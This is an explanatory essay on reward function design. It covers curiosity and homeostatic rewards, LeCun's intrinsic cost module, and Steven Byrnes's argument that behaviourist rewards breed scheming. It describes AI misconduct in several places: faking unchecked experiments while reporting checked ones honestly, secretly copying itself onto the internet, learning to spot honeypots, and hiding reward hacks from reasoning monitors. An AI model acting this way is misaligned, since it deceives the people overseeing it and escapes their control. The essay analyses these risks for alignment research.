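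Byrnes suggests thinking of verifiable rewards as a tradeoff in which developers get a more competent model but a greater risk that it is scheming. Fixing faulty tests should reduce the added risk. He doesn't know whether it can fall to zero, because a model trained to succeed by any means may still learn that it does best by playing along with its training.

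## Rewards for curiosity and for internal needs

Before a program can check an agent's work, somebody has to supply the theorem, answer key or tests. Some researchers try to do without an outside task. They base the reward on the agent's own learning, as in Sutton's suggestion of a reward for understanding the environment better, or on variables inside the agent that represent bodily needs such as hunger. The designer still has to decide what counts as learning, or which needs the agent has and how much each matters.

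### Four formulas for curiosity

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compare several rewards for curiosity, including these four:

- *Visit counts.* The reward for observation o is 1/√(N(o) + 1), where N(o) is how often the agent has seen o before. The first sighting earns 1 and the fourth earns 0.5.
- *Prediction error.* The reward is −log₂ q(o), where q(o) is the probability the agent gave to o beforehand. A fair coin flip earns 1 bit, and an observation the agent was certain of earns 0.
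- *Information gain.* The reward is Σ p(w) log₂(p(w)/q(w)), summed over the possible worlds w, where q(w) and p(w) are the agent's probabilities for w before and after the observation. Finding out which of two equally likely worlds is real earns 1 bit.
- *Empowerment.* The reward is the largest possible value of I(A; O), the information that a sequence of actions A, fixed in advance, carries about the observation O that follows it. Two buttons that reliably produce two different digits are worth 1 bit.

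If an agent keeps flipping a coin it knows to be fair, a reward for prediction error gives it 1 bit per flip forever. A reward based on visit counts shrinks as the agent sees more heads and tails. A reward for information gain is zero because the agent learns nothing about the coin from the flips, and a reward for empowerment is zero because the agent can't influence how the coin lands.

### An alarm and a display

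Viteri and colleagues devised a machine to test whether an agent that maximizes such a reward explores well. The machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. In play mode, it doesn't learn this, but the display stays on and shows a digit and a colour when the agent presses a button. The button determines the digit and chance determines the colour, by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

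One criterion for exploration compares the records that two policies collect. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a fixed random procedure can turn A's records into records that look like B's. The procedure must work in every possible world and to any desired accuracy, but A may run for longer than B.

Inspecting passes this test against playing because the inspecting agent's records include every alarm reading, and anyone who knows the display's rule can make up suitable digits and colours. Playing fails the test against inspecting because nobody can work out the answer the playing agent skipped from its records. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. In the worst case, even the best guess is wrong half the time.

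Here is what the four rewards give in each mode:

| Reward | Inspect | Play | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts, over 100 steps | at most about 20 | about 30 | play |
| Prediction error | 3 bits in total | 1 bit at every second step, forever | play |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0.5 bits per step on average | play |
| Information gain | 1 bit at once, 2 in total | nothing at once, 2 in total | inspect with discounting, a tie without |

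A reward based on visit counts favours playing because a blank display keeps producing the same observation. One based on prediction error favours it because the random colours are unpredictable, even though they carry no information about the machine. An empowerment reward favours it because the agent controls the digit.

These results describe ideal agents that maximize each reward exactly, but trained agents have had similar trouble. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave curious agents a "noisy TV" and an action that changed the channel. The TV slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned the task.

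### When information gain works

With any discount factor below 1, an agent that maximizes information gain inspects, because it learns something immediately. Without discounting, inspecting and playing are equally good. The playing agent starts with even odds that the alarm will ring at some point, and after ten silent readings it puts the chance at 1 in 1,025. On average its uncertainty approaches zero, though it can never rule out a late alarm.

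Viteri and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability. In that case, a policy that explores strictly better than another always has a higher undiscounted total information gain.

The effect of a curiosity reward depends on how it measures a change in belief. Take 16 equally likely worlds, described by four unknown bits. An agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the complete answer and 3 bits for the partial one. Another rule adds up the absolute changes in each world's probability. Learning everything at once moves one probability from 1/16 to 1 and fifteen from 1/16 to 0, a total of 1.875. Learning a single bit changes the probabilities by a total of 1, so learning three bits in a row gives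 a reward of 3, and the agent prefers the partial answer under this rule.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises whenever exploration strictly improves. It measures how badly a policy's records imitate those of many alternatives, and combines the errors using weights the designer picks. In one example, an agent can read only one of two unknown bits, and the weights determine which. They show that no algorithm can compute such a score in every case. On 22 small sets of worlds, a simplified version usually did better than a reward based on squared changes in belief, but it had won none of the comparisons in an earlier benchmark.

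Their criterion is a demanding design standard because it requires good records in every possible world. A designer who only wants the agent to be right on average might not mind that it skipped the inspection. If the designer wants curiosity only as a means to something else, as with the birds that had to find worms, yet another standard is needed.

### Rewards for meeting a need

An agent receives a *homeostatic reward* for bringing an internal variable back towards a set point. The *drive* measures how far the agent's variables are from their set points, and the reward for each step is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Metoyer credits the definition to a 2014 paper by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin.

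For the heater controller, the drive could be the squared difference between the room's temperature and a set point. With a set point of 20 °C, warming the room from 15 to 16 °C lowers the drive from 25 to 16 and gives a reward of 9. With a set point of 10 °C, the same change raises the drive from 25 to 36 and gives a reward of −11.

When an agent has several needs, the formula for the drive affects which one it attends to. Metoyer gives each need a level between 0 and 1, with a set point of 0, and adds up the squares. Reducing a need from 0.8 to 0.6 then earns a reward of 0.28, while reducing another from 0.2 to 0 earns only 0.04. With a plain sum, each reduction would earn 0.2.

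The total reward an agent can get from reducing its needs is limited. The agent gains reward when a need falls and loses the same amount when the need grows back, so its undiscounted total over an episode is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Metoyer's agents begin with three needs at 0.5, which gives a drive of 0.75, so they can earn at most 0.75 from their needs. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards of this kind as safer targets because extreme behaviour gains the agent little.

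### Satisfied agents that didn't solve the task

Metoyer used two small grid puzzles to test whether the ceiling prevents exploitation. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must unlock a door and pick up a ball. Solving either puzzle earns a reward of up to 1, and slower solutions earn less. The agent also has needs for seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors, and all three grow at every step. In some runs, Metoyer made an action that normally does nothing reset every need to zero.

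Agents learned DoorKey in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. They learned KeyCorridor in all 20 runs without the action and in none with it.

Solving the puzzle would have earned more reward. An episode that leaves the puzzle unsolved can earn at most 0.75, but on each of 200 sampled layouts per puzzle, Metoyer found a solution worth at least 1.46, in which the agent pressed reset once or twice and then finished the task. The DoorKey agents collected only about 0.7. The failure is therefore more like that of Jueng's agent with the +5 pit than that of the CoastRunners boat.

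The agents hadn't really learned to tamper either. Their actions stayed almost random, and in two of the four DoorKey settings they pressed reset less often than a random agent would. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that near-random behaviour already keeps the needs low and collects most of the available relief, and that this relief outweighs the rare reward for reaching the goal.

Charging for each reset solved the problem, if the price was high enough:

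| Price per reset | DoorKey runs solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had expected only 3 of 20 at a price of 0.1.

How fast the needs grew also mattered, even without the reset action. At the slowest rates in DoorKey, no agent ended up repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. When the needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents did. In KeyCorridor, agents did this early in training, but nearly all later stopped.

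Rewarding these needs also specified much of the task, since picking up objects and opening doors are steps towards solving the puzzle. When Metoyer kept only the need for new views, agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with slow growth and in none with faster growth, compared with 17 of 20 for a bonus based on visit counts. Metoyer concludes that the earlier advantage came mainly from the hand-picked subgoals.

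Metoyer wrote down predictions before most of the experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. The paper also lists 13 corrections. For example, a rule meant to detect agents that kept repeating rewarded actions twice flagged agents that had learned nothing. An early evaluation gave too much weight to short, successful episodes, and correcting it lowered one success rate from 0.714 to 0.653. Metoyer also redefined a formula after seeing some of the data, and therefore did not count those runs as evidence.

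None of the 13 corrections changes the main comparison, and a gap of 2 against 71 is too large to be due to chance. But the result comes from two small puzzles and one learning algorithm whose settings were barely varied. One untested setting controls how strongly training encourages random actions, which could matter a great deal for agents that never stopped behaving randomly.

### LeCun's intrinsic cost module

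In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022) proposes an agent with both curiosity and bodily needs. The agent minimizes cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes sequences of actions. A world model predicts where each sequence would lead, a cost module scores the predictions, and the agent chooses the sequence with the lowest cost.

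The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is fixed in advance and measures the agent's present discomfort as a single number. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost. According to *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026), the critic learns from past states stored in memory and the intrinsic cost that followed them. If a robot's battery has often run flat after long trips, the critic can assign a high cost to starting another long trip, even while the battery is full.

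LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour, and he acknowledges that the design of this cost determines what the agent is like. He suggests many possible ingredients. The cost could be low when a legged robot stands up, when its energy supply is full, when it meets a new situation, or when people nearby are joyful, and high when the robot is near a fire or holding a dangerous tool. He doesn't give a formula for any of these or say how to weigh them against each other.

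### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that this gap is the hardest part of the design. An agent that minimizes hunger has a reason to take control of its power supply in case people decline to recharge it, and one that seeks novelty has a reason to avoid depending on people who might not provide it. Curiosity may be essential to learning, which would make it hard to remove. Removing both drives also wouldn't be enough, because many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives.

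LeCun hopes that social drives will make the agent kind, but his paper doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes had to guess. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate how true five statements are, on a scale up to 10: the robot is interacting with people, those people are joyful, the robot is in their company, someone is praising it, and someone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with a negative weight on pain. The designers then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

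Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they constantly thank it. This might score 10 on the first four questions and 0 for pain, which would be the best possible score under any choice of weights, just as the paint shaker outscored every real fitness plan. The agent could also edit films of happy people until some odd texture caused the frozen network to wrongly give an even higher score.

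Byrnes accepts that an agent wouldn't necessarily pursue such a plan, but he argues that nobody has given a strong reason to expect that it won't.

A commenter on the essay noted that the intrinsic cost module would receive the world model's internal representation instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the module recognize the situation but would make labelling harder, since people can't easily read those representations. Using them also conflicts with freezing the module, because if the world model keeps learning, a signal that once meant "a person is smiling" may come to mean something else, and the frozen module would still reward it. Another commenter suggested letting the upper levels of the world model change very little over any five-year period. This would give people time to keep up but greatly limit what the agent could learn.

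One could defend LeCun's paper as an early sketch in which every module is vague. Byrnes answers that the order of research matters, because if engineers perfect the rest of the design first, they will know how to build a capable agent before they know how to make it care about anyone.

### What LeCun has published since

Neither LeCun nor his company, AMI Labs, appears to have specified what goes in the module. In his April lecture *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he still presented the 2022 design as his long-term vision. His diagrams include a "task objective" and "guardrail objectives" that implement safety constraints. For a trip from New York to Paris, the task cost is the distance to Paris, but the guardrails are only numbered. AMI Labs promises "controllable and safe" systems on its website but doesn't specify the guardrails there either. In December 2025, Byrnes still called LeCun's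 treatment of intrinsic cost cursory and flawed in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*.

LeCun's lecture also advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a world model, except for adjusting the model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. A planner still needs a cost to minimize, though. In recent experiments, a person supplies it by choosing a goal. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, a paper co-written by LeCun, give a simulated robot an image of the situation it should reach. The top level of its planner minimizes

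‖ẑ − g‖²,

where ẑ is the model's representation of the predicted final state and g is its representation of the goal image. Lower levels plan towards intermediate goals set by the level above. On a maze task with a four-legged robot, using three levels instead of one raised the success rate from 18 to 73 percent. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, also with LeCun, similarly plan using distances between representations.

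This works without any built-in drives, but a distance still reflects a decision about which differences count. In the maze, the higher levels of the model kept the robot's position and lost most of the detail about its legs, because leg positions change too quickly to predict far ahead. That suits the goal of reaching a location, but not the goal of holding a particular pose.

A goal image also doesn't specify how to reach the goal. LeCun often gives clearing the dinner table as an example of what robots can't yet do. If the goal were a picture of an empty table, a robot could match it by sweeping the dishes onto the floor, out of the camera's view. The guardrails would have to prevent that.

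## Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

A curiosity reward can depend on how an agent's beliefs change, which nobody could measure by watching its behaviour alone. Most other rewards depend on outward results such as crashes, exam marks, ratings and test scores. Steven Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The name refers to the school of psychology that studied animals' behaviour and set aside their thoughts and feelings. Byrnes argues that behaviourist rewards will eventually produce powerful agents that hide bad intentions, and suggests letting the reward depend on the agent's thoughts as well.

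### Lying and getting caught

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, starts from the point that a penalty for lying punishes only detected lies. If an undetected lie helps with the task, training reinforces it.

Suppose a research assistant gets a reward of 1 for an honest report, 2 for a faked one that passes review, and −10 for a faked one that the reviewers catch. If they catch a fake with probability d, faking has an expected reward of 2(1 − d) − 10d, or 2 − 12d. Honesty has the higher expected reward whenever d is above 1/12, or about 8 percent. If the reviewers catch 30 percent of fakes and the assistant can't tell which ones they will catch, faking has an expected reward of −1.6, compared with 1 for honesty.

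Now suppose the assistant learns that reviewers always repeat short experiments, which are 30 percent of its work, and never repeat long ones. It can fake the long ones and report the short ones honestly, for an average reward of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 makes no difference, because the assistant never gets caught.

Byrnes expects agents to learn such policies gradually. An agent might first fail to mention something barely worth mentioning, then make its work hard to follow, and eventually cover its tracks. The reviewers reward honesty inconsistently, but they consistently reward a policy of following the rules except when the agent can get away with breaking them.

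He thinks this would end in *scheming*, which means acting cooperative while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm. In his main scenario, which resembles the one with the Spanish tutor, an AI in a laboratory secretly copies itself onto the internet to gather money and power by any means.

Byrnes admits the argument isn't airtight, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the best strategy. He also argues only that the AI would want to escape if it were confident of getting away with it, whether or not it ever gets the chance.

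### Can better detection change what an agent wants?

Developers can try to catch the agent more often by setting up *honeypots*, fake opportunities to misbehave, and punishing the agent when it takes one. Byrnes agrees that this could deter an agent that can't tell a trap from a real opportunity, but he doubts that it would remove the desire to misbehave. He compares the agent to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished after several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the gates open, the prisoner will leave rather than wait in the cell for the police.

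The comparison is imperfect, because the prisoner wanted freedom long before the first punishment, while training helps to form an agent's desires. Byrnes also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the comparison. Someone who likes scones and buys a bad one learns to avoid that kind, but still likes good ones. Similarly, an agent that falls for a honeypot may only learn to recognize honeypots.

A preference for simple rules might help, since "be honest" is simpler than "be honest unless nobody will find out". Byrnes replies that today's algorithms already learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions affect the reward. In Pac-Man, a program can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

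The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested using a reward function that becomes more intelligent along with the agent. Byrnes first objected that the AI assistants checking the agent would be imperfect. A commenter answered that they needn't be perfect, as long as the agent can't systematically exploit them, and accused Byrnes of assuming that only the assistants have flaws. The research assistant example illustrates the commenter's point, because faking is better than honesty only when the research assistant is more than 11/12 sure that the fake will pass review. Reviewers who kept it below that level of confidence would make honesty the better choice in every case, even if they didn't catch every fake.

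After this exchange, Byrnes revised his essay to concede that such assistants might stop an agent from going very far in the wrong direction. But he still expects some rule-breaking to go unnoticed and earn a reward. He compares this to a child who enjoys climbing trees and so wants to go into space. Keeping the child out of a rocket is easy, but preventing the wish would mean keeping the child away from every tree and hill.

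Another possibility is to train the judge on many examples of good and bad behaviour. Byrnes replies that an agent able to fool people can also fool a judge trained on their labels. He cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent won more than 97 percent of games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and its training took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

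Penalizing unfamiliar behaviour would make such tricks harder, but Byrnes thinks it would also stop the agent from having new ideas. To avoid this, one commenter proposes that the reward function estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its score. A strange plan with an estimated value of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would score −5. If a small, safe experiment reduced the standard deviation to 0.5, the plan would score 7.5 and the agent could go ahead. This gives the agent a reason to investigate before it acts, but it doesn't help when the reward function's estimate is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low.

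If training only rewards results that arrive within a few hours, the agent may have no reason to begin a plan that takes years. Byrnes replies that people's plans don't have this limit, citing his ten-year-old son's 30-year career plan. His reply concerns a future kind of AI that plans as people do. He considers the argument weaker for today's language models, which get most of their abilities from imitating text, but thinks it would apply to them if reinforcement learning became the main source of their competence.

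The commenter who defended the AI assistants thought these arguments supported "this might happen" better than "this is doomed". That seems fair. Byrnes shows that training can reward well-hidden misconduct, but the size of the effect depends on how often the agent gets away with it and how it generalizes.

### A spider out of sight

Most people would refuse to press a button that hurt aliens, even if the aliens were so far away that no signal from them could ever reach us. A behaviourist reward can't penalize pressing the button, because nothing the designer could ever observe would change. Byrnes thinks people refuse because the brain's reward function responds directly to the thought of the aliens' suffering, which makes that thought unpleasant.

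He uses a simpler example to explain how this could work. Evolution can build a detector that makes the sight of a large spider unpleasant, but it can't build one for the belief that a spider is nearby and out of sight, because people form that belief in too many ways, such as hearing a warning or remembering where the spider went.

Suppose a person has only the visual detector. At first, believing that a spider is behind the sofa also feels bad, because it resembles seeing one. Say this belief starts with an expected reward of −10, which halves each time the spider stays hidden and nothing unpleasant happens. After ten such experiences, the expected reward is about −0.01, so the person no longer minds a spider behind the sofa. Closing their eyes when a spider is in view would also seem to be a good way to avoid the negative reward.

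Byrnes proposes an extra step between the detector and the reward:

1. The detector responds to a visible spider and triggers a penalty.
2. A separate predictor learns which of the person's thoughts accompany that response.
3. When the spider is hidden, the detector falls silent, but many of the same thoughts are still active.
4. The predictor recognizes them and triggers a real penalty.

The reward now depends on a belief, so if the predictor's penalty is −8, the person's expectation settles near −8 no matter how long the spider stays hidden.

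The predictor must not unlearn this in the same way. For the similar case of recognizing other people, Byrnes suggests that the brain updates a predictor only when the senses detect somebody. The predictor can then respond to thoughts about absent people without learning from their absence that they don't matter.

Pausing the learning can prevent an agent from adapting too closely to the flaws in its reward, but it also preserves mistakes, and what the agent ends up wanting may depend on the order of its early experiences. The designer has to choose when the predictor should learn and when it should stop, and Byrnes has no neat solution to this dilemma.

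### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks two social drives work in a similar way. One of them, *sympathy reward*, depends on how another person seems to be feeling. It is unpleasant to see a friend suffer, or to learn that a friend in another country is suffering.

*Approval reward* depends on what other people think of us. We can get it from impressing a friend or somebody we admire, and a weaker form of it from imagining that we have impressed them. Somebody who realizes that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment gets the reward at that moment, although only their thoughts have changed. Byrnes suspects that many people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day and get a little reward each time. He thinks pride comes partly from this habit.

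An agent can receive these rewards while it is still considering an action, before there is any result. The Spanish tutor, for example, could raise a user's expected mark from 85 to 86 by stealing money. If its reward fell by 5 when it pictured the user's disgust at the theft, honest tutoring would be worth more than stealing, even if nobody would ever find out. But a theft that raised the mark by 6 would still be worthwhile, so someone has to decide how large the penalty should be.

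### What the evidence supports

Anyone can observe that people care about absent friends and feel pride when alone, but how the brain produces these feelings is much less certain. Byrnes places the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the learning that uses it in areas such as the cortex and basal ganglia. His predictors, and the rule for when they learn, are further hypotheses based on this division.

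In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls this work "armchair hypothesizing" that needs experimental data, especially detailed maps of the connections between neurons. Even the claim that the brain uses reinforcement learning is controversial. Byrnes says the claim is false if the term covers only the algorithms that AI researchers now publish under that name. It is much easier to defend in psychology's older, broader sense, in which animals repeat actions that have had good results.

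Curiosity rewards show that engineers can make a reward depend on an agent's beliefs. These rewards only need to measure how much the beliefs change or how wrong they were, whereas a sympathy reward needs to identify what a thought is about. Byrnes says that the brain's social drives rely on a rudimentary form of interpretability, the practice of working out what a neural network's internal activity means. An artificial version of these drives would need something similar, and he has not demonstrated one.

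### Which thoughts to reward

Access to an agent's thoughts doesn't settle what to do with them. Suppose a household robot believes that its user is in pain. It can help, which ends the pain and costs 0.2 in effort. It can do nothing and keep thinking about the pain, or it can turn its attention to something else. Here are three reward functions that use the same thoughts:

| Reward for the thought | Help | Keep thinking about the pain | Think about something else |
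|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for thinking that the user is in pain | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 for thinking that the user is in pain | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 for thinking that the user is well | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the robot does best by ignoring the user, even though the rule looks compassionate. The second rewards the robot for the user's pain. Only the third makes helping the best option, and even that fails if the robot can persuade itself that the user is fine, because it then gets 1 without helping. This is a version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box inside the robot's mind.

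People find similar ways out. Byrnes mentions *compassion fatigue*, in which people shut others out because feeling for them is too hard, and people who spend more and more time with imaginary friends or films instead of real company. He argues that human brains still manage the problem well enough, through various tricks, so it is premature to call it unsolvable.

A reward for imagined approval also requires choosing whose approval counts. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels proud to wear them, and someone whose friends admire theft may feel proud of stealing.

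### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a partial view of how the model reached its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the written reasoning as well. The run therefore provides some evidence about penalizing thoughts.

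During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but hacking did not decline. Features of the model's solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If hacks increased at the same rate as those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

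In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop.

As with lies, a penalty for thinking about cheating in practice penalizes only the thoughts that the reward function can detect. Some models may also be good at controlling what their reasoning reveals. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), quoting Google's figures, notes that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before the test existed.

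Byrnes wants to use signals from inside the network, with a predictor that would stop learning at certain times. Google's run did not test this proposal because it used written reasoning, which a model can change without changing its plans. But a commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that an agent might also learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. He noted that his pessimistic argument already applies to some rewards that depend on thoughts, such as curiosity, which he believes makes an agent harder to align.

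### Cruelty, intelligence and upbringing

Human social drives are an odd model for a safe machine, since people with these drives also bully, torture and go to war. Byrnes thinks a single brain circuit produces both compassion and spite, and that a motivation to act aggressively in some situations is innate. Approval reward can also encourage cruelty. For example, a person who mocks a stranger's skinny jeans may enjoy imagining how friends who hate skinny jeans would react, and later enjoy telling them about it. A designer would have to copy the useful parts of these drives without the rest, and decide how strong each part should be. Byrnes notes that people in whom almost any innate drive is extremely strong or weak tend to have serious psychological problems.

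Some of Byrnes's readers doubt that human drives would have the same effect in a much more intelligent mind. After long reflection, one person may conclude that every mind capable of suffering matters, including a computer program, while another may conclude that only biological creatures matter. One commenter argues that both conclusions fit the rewards people receive in ordinary life, so an AI with human-like drives might reach either one, or something stranger. Byrnes thinks that believing a program is suffering could trigger the sympathy drive. He treats such questions as secondary to preventing an AI from secretly planning a takeover, and is unsure whether solving that problem would make the others manageable.

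An agent's thoughts also become harder to read as it gets more intelligent. Byrnes expects advanced agents to invent concepts that nobody has had before, so a judge trained on human ideas might not be able to tell what such an agent was thinking about, let alone whether to reward it.

Rewards may also matter less than what an agent has already learned and how well its environment suits it. Byrnes contrasts people, who can learn to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Two readers replied that they don't think a better reward function explains most of the difference, because a learner driver has already spent years seeing and moving through the world, and engineers have spent a century adapting roads and cars to human abilities. Their objection is convincing about the speed of learning, but it doesn't explain why people care about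 one another.

Another reader suggested that socializing in childhood might matter more than innate drives. Byrnes replied that plenty of sociopaths grow up in loving families and that wild animals raised as pets often maul their owners. These cases suggest that a good upbringing isn't enough, but they don't show that the right reward function would be enough either. Byrnes agrees that a plan would also have to cover the training environment.

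### Byrnes's call for a new field

Byrnes doesn't offer a finished reward function, and he writes that "no one knows" what the right one is. He ends his essay on behaviourist rewards by admitting that he hasn't explained exactly how rewards based on thoughts would escape his own argument. He wants researchers to start a field of reward function design. Neuroscientists would study how the brain's reward function leads, at least sometimes, to compassion and respect for norms, while AI researchers would look for kinds of reward that the textbooks don't cover. If no reward function can make an agent care about people, he would want to know that too.

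In 2026 he stated his warning more broadly, explicitly covering any future general AI that chooses its actions through reinforcement learning or by searching through possible plans, which would include planners like LeCun's. He excluded today's language models because they still rely mostly on imitation. He wrote that nobody yet has a plan for making the AI he was warning about friendly, and that developers shouldn't build it until someone has a much better plan.

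One reader suggested starting with small simulations in which an agent sees information it isn't supposed to use, such as a coding agent that sometimes sees the tests. Researchers could then try many rewards based on the agent's internal activity, including penalties for patterns that initially accompany misbehaviour, and record how quickly the agent learns to cheat under each reward.

Another reader proposed putting many agents in a shared world and having a program search for rewards that make them cooperate. Byrnes thinks researchers will need trial and error to set the strength of each drive, but only after theorists have found a family of reward functions that includes some good ones. Even then, a reward that worked in the simulation might fail outside it. For example, the agents might learn to feel compassion for other AIs but not for people.
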